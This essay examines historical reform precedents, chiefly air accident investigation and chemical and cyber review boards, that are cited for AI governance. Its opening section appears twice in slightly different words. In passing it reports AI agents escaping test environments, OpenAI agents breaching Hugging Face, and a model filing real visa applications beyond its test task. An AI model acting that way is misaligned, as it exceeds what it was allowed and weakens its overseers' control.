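# Historical reform precedents invoked in AI governance proposals

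## The argument from precedent and the preconditions it depends on

People who want governments to control advanced AI often propose copying an existing institution, such as the board that investigates plane crashes or the agency that approves drugs. They cite that institution as a precedent, meaning a reason to expect that a similar one would work for AI. Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Recent proposals include a new federal investigative agency, which experts called for after AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026 (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Urgency Is Real'*), and a review board for cyber and AI matters, which a bipartisan bill in the US Congress proposed that November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

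The table lists five of the originals and the AI version that people propose for each.

| Original | What it does | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), US | Investigates transport accidents, names a probable cause and recommends changes | A board that investigates AI incidents |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, US | Collects confidential reports of unsafe situations from pilots, controllers and others | Confidential reporting for people who build or use AI |
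| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Gives two rival governments a direct line in a crisis | A US–China line for AI incidents |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Accounts for nuclear material and inspects sites, to detect diversion to weapons | An international inspectorate for AI development and the chips behind it |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US | Judges evidence of safety and benefit before a company may sell a drug | Approval before a company releases a powerful model |

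Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot take back.

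Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in operations or chips. Regulators like it because they can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*).

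### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument from precedent has four premises.

1. Track record: the institution reduced harm.
2. Mechanism: it did so by a stated mechanism, under stated preconditions. A precondition is a fact about the original setting without which the institution would not have worked.
3. Transfer: those preconditions hold for AI.
4. Timing: people can found the AI version in time, before the harm it is supposed to prevent.

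If all four premises are true, there is good reason to expect the copied reform to work. Separating the premises helps because objections that sound alike often apply to different ones, and answering one objection does not answer another.

The objections to an "IAEA for AI" that Hatz collects challenge different preconditions of the argument from precedent. Some critics doubt the track record, either because the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement or, more generally, because history offers no counterfactuals, so we can't know how the Cold War would have gone without inspectors. Others doubt that the precedent transfers to AI, because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private firms lead AI development where states led nuclear development, and nothing has produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. The worry that AI develops faster than institutions can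 respond is about timing, and it would stand even if the analogy were perfect.

Objections to the mechanism are rarer and, to my reader's possible surprise, often the most damaging.

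## The argument from precedent and the preconditions it depends on

People who want governments to control advanced AI often propose copying an existing institution, such as the board that investigates plane crashes or the agency that approves drugs. They cite that institution as a precedent, meaning a reason to expect that a similar one would work for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain alone. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, experts called for a new federal investigative agency (*'Urgency Is Real'*, Common Dreams, 2026). In November, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta, 2026).

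The table lists five of the originals and the AI version that people propose for each.

| Original | What it does | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), US | Investigates transport accidents, names a probable cause and recommends changes | A board that investigates AI incidents |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, US | Collects confidential reports of unsafe situations from pilots, controllers and others | Confidential reporting for people who build or use AI |
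| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Gives two rival governments a direct line in a crisis | A US–China line for AI incidents |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Accounts for nuclear material and inspects sites, to detect diversion to weapons | An international inspectorate for AI development and the chips behind it |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US | Judges evidence of safety and benefit before a company may sell a drug | Approval before a company releases a powerful model |

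Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot take back once they are published.

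Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in operations or chips. Regulators like it because they can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

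### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument from precedent has four premises.

1. Track record: the institution reduced harm.
2. Mechanism: it did so by a stated mechanism, under stated preconditions. A precondition is a fact about the original setting without which the institution would not have worked.
3. Transfer: those preconditions hold for AI.
4. Timing: people can found the AI version in time, before the harm it is supposed to prevent.

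If all four premises are true, there is good reason to expect the copied reform to work. Separating them helps because objections that sound alike often challenge different premises and need separate answers.

Some of the objections to an "IAEA for AI" that Hatz collects concern the track record. Critics point out that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement and, more generally, that history offers no counterfactuals, so nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the inspectors. Other critics doubt that the model would transfer to AI, because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private firms dominate AI where states controlled early nuclear work, and nothing has produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. The worry that AI develops faster than institutions can respond is about timing, and it would stand even if the analogy were otherwise perfect.

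Objections to the mechanism are easier to miss. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Someone who credits inspections alone overlooks these preconditions and will not think to check whether they hold for AI.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these benefits requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. That seems right, but it only justifies studying the precedent, and anyone who wants to found a similar institution for AI still needs the four premises.

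### The five preconditions

Causation is clear when investigators can establish what produced the harm well enough to convince those who must act. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably fail this test. As *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out, the origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and a pathogen might bear no sign that AI helped design it. The company whose model was used may not have kept the conversations, or may prefer to hide them.

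An available fix is a known remedy that removes the cause of a problem at a bearable cost. A laboratory could trace exactly how one of its models came to deceive a user and still have no training method that prevents it. A stopgap, which buys time without removing the cause, can be available before the cause is known. In March 1960 a Lockheed Electra airliner lost a wing over Indiana, and all 63 people aboard died. Within three days the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) had cut the type's top speed as a stopgap, and it soon cut it again. Lockheed did not explain the failure until May, according to the FAA's historical chronology (FAA, 2022).

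Power to act on findings means that some body can impose a remedy once it is known. The Electra case shows that a known remedy may not be imposed. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated air accidents, unanimously recommended grounding every Electra that had not passed inspection since the crash, but the head of the FAA declined. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents today, cannot order remedies either. In February 2026 it wrote to lawmakers that a bill responding to the previous year's collision near Reagan National Airport would leave out many of its recommendations, including a requirement for collision-warning equipment (NTSB, 2026). The board later supported a revised bill, as PBS reported in *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill*.

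The "few actors" precondition holds when so few parties can cause the harm that others can name, watch and bargain with them. Ansari notes that rules based on training compute made sense when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations. Developers can now make a model more capable after training, by letting it compute for longer on each problem or by giving it tools, and they can compress models to run on consumer hardware. In June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A hotline between two governments does little about threats of this kind. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses the worm example to argue for looking past the big developers.

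Rivals have a shared interest when both prefer avoiding the harm to exploiting it. Even when there are only two, they may still race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race, in which the winner takes nearly everything. In equilibrium, each side is indifferent between leading and following, so the payoffs are equal: $L = F$. The cost of a disaster, $D$, enters both payoffs in the same way and cancels. A shock that raises everyone's estimate of $D$ therefore does little to relieve the pressure to deploy first, and a side that rates its own odds above its rival's will speed up. The model is stylised, and its result depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption. According to the paper, the payoffs would change if a shock were severe enough to bring in liability rules, or if the rivals agreed to share the winnings.

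A reform can sometimes work without shared interest if someone has the power to impose it. A legislature, for example, can force a rule on firms that do not want it. Nobody can do the same to sovereign states, so a hotline or an inspectorate between states depends on shared interest much more than a domestic regulator does.

### A worked case: the Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart, bound for Kansas City and Chicago. Their planned routes crossed near the Grand Canyon, at altitudes 2,000 feet apart. To avoid turbulence, the TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, United's altitude, but the controller refused. The crew then got permission to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. This put them at 21,000 feet anyway, under visual flight rules, which made the pilots responsible for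 seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The two airliners collided at about 10:31 a.m., and all 128 people aboard died.

The collision only partly met the precondition of clear causation. Investigators had no reliable witnesses, but they used paint marks and propeller cuts to reconstruct the contact, which lasted less than half a second. They concluded that the pilots did not see each other in time and that the reason could not be determined. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* lists cloud, the limits of cockpit windows and eyesight, a detour for the view, and poor traffic information from the ground as possible reasons. The last seconds hardly mattered for reform, though. A controller in Salt Lake City had held both position reports for about 18 minutes, and they gave the same altitude and the same estimated time at the next reporting line. The rules did not require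 the controller to warn the pilots, because the aircraft were outside controlled airspace.

Engineers already had most of the fix. A special committee had recommended new navigation beacons in the late 1940s, controllers were using radar around large airports, and many experts wanted "positive control", under which controllers separate all aircraft in a block of airspace in any weather. A 1955 report had called the need critical, and an adviser to President Eisenhower was drawing up a plan when the airliners collided. But money was short, and civil and military aviation could not agree on a navigation system.

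The precondition that there be few actors held only loosely, because any pilot could cause a collision and there were too many pilots to bargain with. But airlines and armed services did most of the flying that mattered here, and a handful of organisations could settle the rules for them. These organisations also shared an interest in preventing collisions, though they disagreed over cost and control of the airspace. In August 1956 they agreed on a compromise navigation system that had been under negotiation before the crash, and in November 1957 the airlines' association endorsed an independent federal agency.

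The power to act came last. The Civil Aeronautics Administration was a weak, poorly funded part of the Commerce Department, and the accident report contained no recommendations. In December 1957 the administration designated nearly all airspace above 24,000 feet as controlled, but pilots could still choose visual rules in clear weather. In April 1958 an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and on May 20 a military trainer hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a new agency the next day. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, and FAA records show that the new agency received authority over both civil and military use of the airspace.

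Reform took a little over two years and two more fatal collisions, even though the plan was half-written before the first one and a single legislature could impose it. In December 1960, after the reform, a United DC-8 and a TWA Super Constellation collided over New York, killing 134 people. According to the FAA's *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*, the overhaul had reduced the chance of such collisions but not eliminated it.

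### Waiting for a disaster

The Grand Canyon collision was a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. A near-miss could have caused serious harm but did not. In February 1959, a Pan American 707 dived from 35,000 to 6,000 feet while its captain was out of the cockpit. He returned and regained control, and two months later the FAA began strictly enforcing a neglected rule that crew stay at their stations.

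In AI governance, a limited AI disaster or near-miss that alerts people before a catastrophe is usually called a warning shot. Because an event counts as a warning shot only if it alerts people, warning shots are hard to recognise at the time. The writer Gwern, in a comment quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls a warning shot a conclusion rather than an observation, because what alarms one person looks to another like a minor bug. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that could not load a practice government form during tests between May and August 2026. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Readers will disagree about whether this incident shows a model acting outside its instructions or just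 a broken test page.

Many people concerned about AI risk expect a warning shot to bring the reforms they cannot get now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible warning shots, such as a small-scale disaster or an AI's failed attempt at some misaligned action, and calls for historical case studies of what leads to effective change. A disaster could meet only some of the five preconditions. The alarm it causes can increase budgets and get an agency its powers, as alarm did in 1958, but a disaster cannot reduce the number of actors or invent a remedy, and it may not align rivals.

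A warning shot may also push policy the wrong way. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon and the laboratories then argue that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which argues for halting frontier development now, sets eight criteria for a warning shot that works. One is public attribution to AI, which counts even if AI was not actually responsible. Such attribution may be enough for a backlash, but it is less than clear causation, and a regulator who acts on a mistaken cause will probably impose the wrong fix.

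The incidents of 2026 have already tested the power to act. After OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the investigations were limited and voluntary, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but their rules do not require an independent investigation. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

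## How the US air accident investigator works

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aircraft crash in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. In mid-2025 the board had only 412 employees and an annual budget of $145 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

### Why the board is independent

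In 1926 Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate aircraft accidents. The job passed in 1940 to the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose investigators later handled the Grand Canyon collision. In 1967 Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and created the NTSB to investigate transport accidents of every kind. It hoped that one body with one clear task would do more for safety than several separate agencies. The board was nominally independent but sat inside the department for administrative purposes.

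That was awkward because the department also contained the FAA, which runs air traffic control and regulates aircraft and airlines, and so might be partly at fault for a crash. The department also had to keep transport adequate, efficient and safe, and these aims can conflict. Congress therefore took the board out of the department with the Independent Safety Board Act, which became law in January 1975. The background memo in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022) traces this history and explains that the board was separated because an accident may expose failings in the system that the department runs.

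The board still uses that freedom. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, it cited the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing factor in the 2024 blowout of a door plug on an Alaska Airlines jet.

### From wreckage to recommendations

After a major accident, the NTSB sends a "go-team" of specialists, who take turns being on call around the clock. An investigator-in-charge leads them, and each specialist handles a defined part of the investigation. One documents the wreckage and calculates the angle at which the aircraft hit the ground. Another reconstructs what the crew did in the days before the flight. Others examine the engines, the weather, air traffic control or the evacuation. If the crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI or local police take over, because the NTSB does not investigate crimes.

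Meanwhile, teams at headquarters in Washington work on the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder. The specialists in the field stay for a few days to several weeks, and then some continue examining evidence elsewhere. The engine group, for example, may go to the manufacturer's plant to take an engine apart.

Many of the people in these groups do not work for the NTSB. Under its "party system", the board invites organisations with relevant expertise to join the investigation. These parties usually include the airline, the unions, and the makers of the airframe and engines. The FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the rest. A major investigation can involve a dozen parties and more than 100 specialists, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. The board could hardly manage without this outside help. Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, which examines criticism of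 this dependence, counts fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year.

The NTSB bars the parties from sending lawyers, and their staff report to it while they work on the case. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. As the NTSB's *The Party System* explains, they may submit their own view of the cause, which the NTSB publishes with the other evidence.

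NTSB staff then draft a report. In major cases, the five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on it in a public meeting. They decide on the probable cause and any safety recommendations. The board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. Between 2016 and 2020, the aviation reports that went to the members took 19 months on average.

Most investigations determine a probable cause but lead to no recommendations. In the year to September 2024, the aviation office issued 1,839 reports that only determined probable cause and seven that led to a total of 35 recommendations. Recommendations may go to the FAA, a manufacturer, an airline or a state government, and none of them has to comply. Across all kinds of transport, the board issued 141 recommendations that year and closed 48 as acceptably resolved. At the end of the year, a total of 1,113 recommendations were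 still open, 285 of them in aviation.

A recommendation can stay open even when the recipient is not stalling. The National Academies point out that the FAA must meet legal requirements before it can make a rule, and that public criticism of the agency for ignoring the NTSB rarely takes this into account. The NTSB writes no rules, so it can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next accident.

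### Keeping the report out of court

Federal law bars litigants from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, even though the side using them argued that it had cited only facts (Mondaq, *Federal court strikes NTSB report and expert opinion that relied on it*).

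The bar covers the board's report, which contains its conclusions, but not the investigators' factual report, which federal regulations treat as separate. Lawyers can still build a case on the facts, but they cannot show a jury the board's finding of probable cause, which jurors might treat as a verdict. Even Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for crash victims' families and a critic of the board, accepted that reasoning in Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999).

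The law gives companies some protection when they cooperate, but far less than immunity. If a manufacturer hands over a damaging document, it may later be used against the manufacturer in court. Lawsuits over a single crash can cost the companies involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The TWA 800 dispute

In July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Salvage crews recovered more than 95 per cent of the aircraft from the sea. Investigators wanted to know whether the air conditioning unit was close enough to the centre fuel tank to produce flammable vapour. Boeing disputed the theory and told the NTSB that it had no studies that would settle the question.

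Boeing had a study showing a potential vapour problem on 747s. Getting the company to acknowledge and release it took three years and involved the chairman of a Senate subcommittee, Congress's audit office and a freedom of information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions. That may be true, since company officials had discussed the study openly at a 1999 conference on the military version of the 747. Even so, the miscommunication kept the study from the investigators as effectively as deliberate concealment would have.

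Defenders of the party system argue that the parties keep one another honest because their interests conflict. Norman Mineta, who had overseen the NTSB in Congress, told Salon that each party has to convince the others, and that for every party pushing the inquiry one way, another pushes back. This works when the parties are arguing over evidence they can all see. A pilots' union can challenge Boeing's reading of a piece of wreckage, but it can't bring up a Boeing study it doesn't know exists. Douglas Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, said he had met delays, shading and misleading statements from parties "all the time".

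Both sides could cite the Boeing 737's rudder. After a United Airlines 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, key rudder parts went missing for months while Boeing and United were examining them. They turned up at a United facility, and the NTSB accepted that it was an honest mistake. Later the two companies found another 737 with rudder trouble and told the board only after they had had a chance to run their own tests. The board publicly criticised them for the delay. But Boeing's testing also found the flaw that could jam the rudder. The company took the result to the NTSB, and the redesign and retrofit cost well over $100 million. Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, took this as proof that the system worked. O'Reilly answered that the public should not have to depend on a defendant's good faith. The board could have subpoenaed documents but rarely did, because it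 preferred to keep relations cooperative.

Under political pressure, Hall commissioned a $400,000 review from the research organisation RAND. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system usually works well, despite conflicts of interest that could compromise an investigation or appear to. It also found serious weaknesses in the board itself, including poor training, equipment and facilities. Cynthia Lebow, who led the study, had told Congress that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42. She wanted to keep the parties but have the board draw more on the Air Force, NASA and universities. That would give investigators someone else to ask, though outside experts have no more access to a company's files than a pilots' union does.

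### What the method relies on

Investigators can often say what happened because the aircraft recorded it, and they know less when the recording is lost. In January 2023 an American Airlines 777 crossed a runway at New York's JFK airport in front of a Delta 737 that was taking off. An automatic warning alerted the controller, who cancelled the takeoff, and nobody was hurt. Both planes' cockpit voice recorders held only two hours of sound and had recorded over the incident before investigators could hear it. The NTSB repeated its call for 25-hour recorders.

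Software makes causes harder to find even with good recorders. Lebow warned in 1999 that future accidents would be fewer but far more complex. A severed rudder cable is easy to identify, but an electrical signal may leave no trace. In an aircraft with millions of data points, she said, a glitch in one system can cause a glitch in another, and it is sometimes impossible to work out what happened.

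The method also depends on aircraft being nearly identical. In February 2024 a United 737 landed at Newark with its rudder pedals stuck. Tests that July pointed to a part made by Collins Aerospace, and the NTSB realised that the rudder controls of other 737s with the same part could jam too. In September, with the investigation still open, it issued urgent recommendations. The NTSB needed to address them only to Boeing and the FAA, because one company had designed all the aircraft and one agency regulated them.

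Having few manufacturers also helps because the people who understand an aircraft best work for the company that built it. That company can expect to deal with the NTSB again, so it has a reason to protect its reputation with the board, although TWA 800 showed that this is not always enough.

Finally, someone must be able to impose the remedy. The FAA can order changes to every US aircraft of a given type, as it did when it cut the Electra's permitted speed. Without such a regulator, each airline could choose whether to follow the NTSB's recommendations. The board says that many safety features in today's aircraft began as its recommendations. If so, the FAA deserves part of the credit, because it made them compulsory.

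### The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided as the jet approached Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

Evidence of the danger existed before the accident. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that aeroplanes near the airport had received 15,000 alerts about nearby helicopters between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 cases, a few feet in the wrong direction could have caused the same kind of accident. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said "the data was there" but admitted that nobody had analysed it effectively. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told The Banner that the alerts might not have caused alarm because crews could usually see that the helicopter would pass behind them, and the arrangement had worked for decades.

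The NTSB mostly starts work after something has gone wrong, so it is poorly placed to notice a pattern like this in time. Other schemes, such as the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, are supposed to catch hazards earlier.

Once the board did investigate, it was thorough, publishing more than 19,000 pages of evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations in a year. It also identified a clear cause, blaming the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, according to Aero Corner.

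Some of the fixes required no new law. Within six weeks of the crash, the board called for a ban on some helicopter flights near the airport, and Duffy said he would adopt it. The FAA has since stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended making a collision-warning system called ADS-B In compulsory, but the FAA has not done so, as CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position using its counterpart, ADS-B Out. ADS-B In shows pilots the aircraft around them and can sound an alert. The NTSB simulated the accident and found that such a system would have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision, and again at 35 seconds.

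That left Congress, where the Senate passed the ROTOR Act. The act required ADS-B In and cut back a military exemption from broadcasting. The Black Hawk had not been broadcasting that night, partly because of an equipment fault, but its crew also had permission to fly without broadcasting. In February 2026 the Senate's bill failed in the House by 264 votes to 133, one switched vote short of the two-thirds that the procedure required. The House's own bill, the ALERT Act, left more to the FAA and gave the military more leeway. The NTSB first opposed the ALERT Act, then supported it after revisions in March.

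The House passed the ALERT Act, and the two chambers spent months trying to reconcile their bills. In October the Army released its own investigation, which also favoured ADS-B In for flights over dense urban areas. The Army had finished the investigation in May, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

On November 17, 2026, House and Senate leaders announced an agreement in principle to require civil aircraft that must have ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well. Walsh (2026) reported the next day, in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, that they had not settled the rules for military aircraft. The FAA can require changes to civil aircraft, but one of the two aircraft in this collision was an Army helicopter, and its exemption rests partly on a defence law that only Congress can repeal. Nearly 22 months after the crash, the agreement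 was still not law. If Congress does not pass a bill before its session ends, lawmakers will have to start again in 2027.

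## What happened when the accident board was copied for chemicals and software

The United States has copied the NTSB for at least two other fields. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial sites. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) reviewed serious computer security failures from 2022 until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Like the NTSB, both could find causes and recommend changes but could not order anyone to make them.

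### The Chemical Safety Board

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. After this and several accidents in the United States, Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, but the board did not start work until 1998. The eight-year gap between the law and a working board is a bad sign for the timing premise, at least in a field that moves as fast as AI.

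The CSB's budget for 2026 is about $14 million, roughly a tenth of what the NTSB had in 2025. The law provides for five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for fixed five-year terms. The board had only three members when the White House proposed closing it in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

Two of the five preconditions mostly hold for chemical accidents. Causation is often clear, because an explosion leaves wreckage and plant records behind. A fix is also often available, such as remote isolation equipment, which lets operators shut off a leaking section of a plant without going near it. After three disasters in 2019 in which a lack of this equipment played a part, the CSB recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)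 act on it. More than two years later, the recommendations were still open and the board was repeating its warning, according to *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), a post on the small news blog Bureaucracy Times.

The EPA and OSHA can act on the CSB's findings by making binding rules. The Clean Air Act requires both agencies to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 180 days, but they may decline them. Their job is harder than that of the FAA, which deals with nearly identical aircraft. Chemical plants differ from one another, so a regulator usually has to write a general rule for thousands of sites whose owners can all dispute the cost. Because the chemical industry doesn't meet the "few actors" precondition, the agencies' power to act is harder to use.

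Nobody can say with confidence how much harm the CSB has prevented. Gross (2026) reported in *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* that chemical releases that hurt or killed people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. This rise makes the track record premise hard to defend for chemicals on accident numbers alone. It doesn't show that the board failed, since the board neither writes nor enforces the rules, and the number might have risen further without it.

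### Attempts to close the chemical board

During his first term, President Trump repeatedly proposed ending the CSB's funding, and Congress kept or raised it each time. In 2025 he again proposed closing the board, this time by October 2026, and the CSB's own budget request included no funding. Experts thought the wording of the request probably came from the White House rather than the board's leaders, according to EHN's *White House proposal would shut down the nation's top chemical safety agency*, which summarises a Washington Post report.

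The administration said the closure was meant to promote fiscal responsibility and redefine the government's proper role. The House proposed about $8.2 million for the board and the Senate about $14.4 million, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers. In early 2026 Congress settled on roughly the Senate's figure, and Trump signed the funding into law.

The reprieve covered only one year. On May 26, 2026, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The CSB sent a team, but the president's next budget proposal again threatened the board's funding, and OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that the money might run out before the investigation was complete. The board was still issuing warnings in November.

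Some of the board's defenders come from the industry it investigates. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association of chemical companies, lobbied to keep it and called its reports a valuable resource. The Chlorine Institute said it was "deeply concerned" and asked for full funding. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) points out that the CSB, unlike a regulator, issues no citations. This may explain the industry's support, since companies can learn from one another's accidents without being fined. If so, the board's lack of power has helped it survive.

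### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) by executive order in May 2021, after Russian intelligence hacked US government agencies. The hackers got in through SolarWinds, a company whose software the agencies used, and exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. The board's first assignment was to review this attack.

An executive order can't give a board its own funding or the power to subpoena documents or testimony, so the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which was set up by one, had neither. Its 15 members were volunteers, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector, and it had no full-time staff. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where its chair, Robert Silvers, was a senior official. Tarah Wheeler, a cybersecurity executive who had co-written a Harvard report on how such a board should work,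 told ProPublica that the government had adopted none of the report's recommendations.

The board's first review, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that runs on millions of computers. The board made 19 recommendations and found that the flaw had led to no significant attacks on critical infrastructure. Its second review, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers who extorted companies and government agencies.

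At a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Wheeler said both reviews amounted to telling people to install updates and use better login checks, which everyone already knew. She compared them to a crash report that blames the pilot for flying into the ground and advises pilots not to do it again. John Miller, representing the technology industry, said the Lapsus$ review seemed to repeat other people's advice. Silvers responded to such criticism by pointing to results, including new federal rules on mobile phones. The Federal Communications Commission had also cited the second review when it warned phone companies about criminals who take over a victim's number.

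### What the Microsoft review found

The third review was much better. It covered an intrusion in May and June 2023, when a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. Anyone who held the key could forge a login. Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces how a single stolen key could do so much damage:

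1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021.
2. It was replacing keys of this kind by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.
3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too.
4. Microsoft did not notice the forged logins. The State Department did, using a custom alert that relied on a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

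The board never learned how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to settle the matter. In September 2023 it published a blog post saying the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a system crash. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, and told the board so in November. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it several times.

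The precondition of clear causation was only partly met, but the board knew enough to act. It identified several measures that would have stopped or limited the attack, each already in use at one or more of the large cloud companies. To address the missing evidence, it recommended that companies keep records of access to such keys for at least two years after a key expires. The NTSB's call for 25-hour cockpit recorders addresses the same problem.

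The review concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and made 25 recommendations. Microsoft had already closed the hole by early July 2023, before the review began. After the report, it announced changes and promised to carry out all the recommendations that applied to it. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that security was now the top priority. How much these promises changed the company is hard to judge from outside. The corrected blog post is a smaller result but easier to credit to the board. Customers had been relying on a false account of the theft for six months.

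### Conflicts of interest and the missing SolarWinds review

Smith complained that the board included executives from Google and other competitors of Microsoft. But three private-sector members, including a Google executive who was the board's vice chair, had stepped aside from the review. Senator Ron Wyden worried instead that a board with a majority of federal officials would go easy on the government.

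The NTSB also depends on industry experts but keeps them out of the analysis, whereas the CSRB made them members. Wheeler said an NTSB built this way would consist of the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta Airlines. Trey Herr, a policy researcher at the Atlantic Council, thought some conflicts of interest were unavoidable because people with no ties to these systems would know too little about them. He proposed a core of full-time members and a list of substitutes for anyone who had to step aside, which seems a reasonable answer to both complaints.

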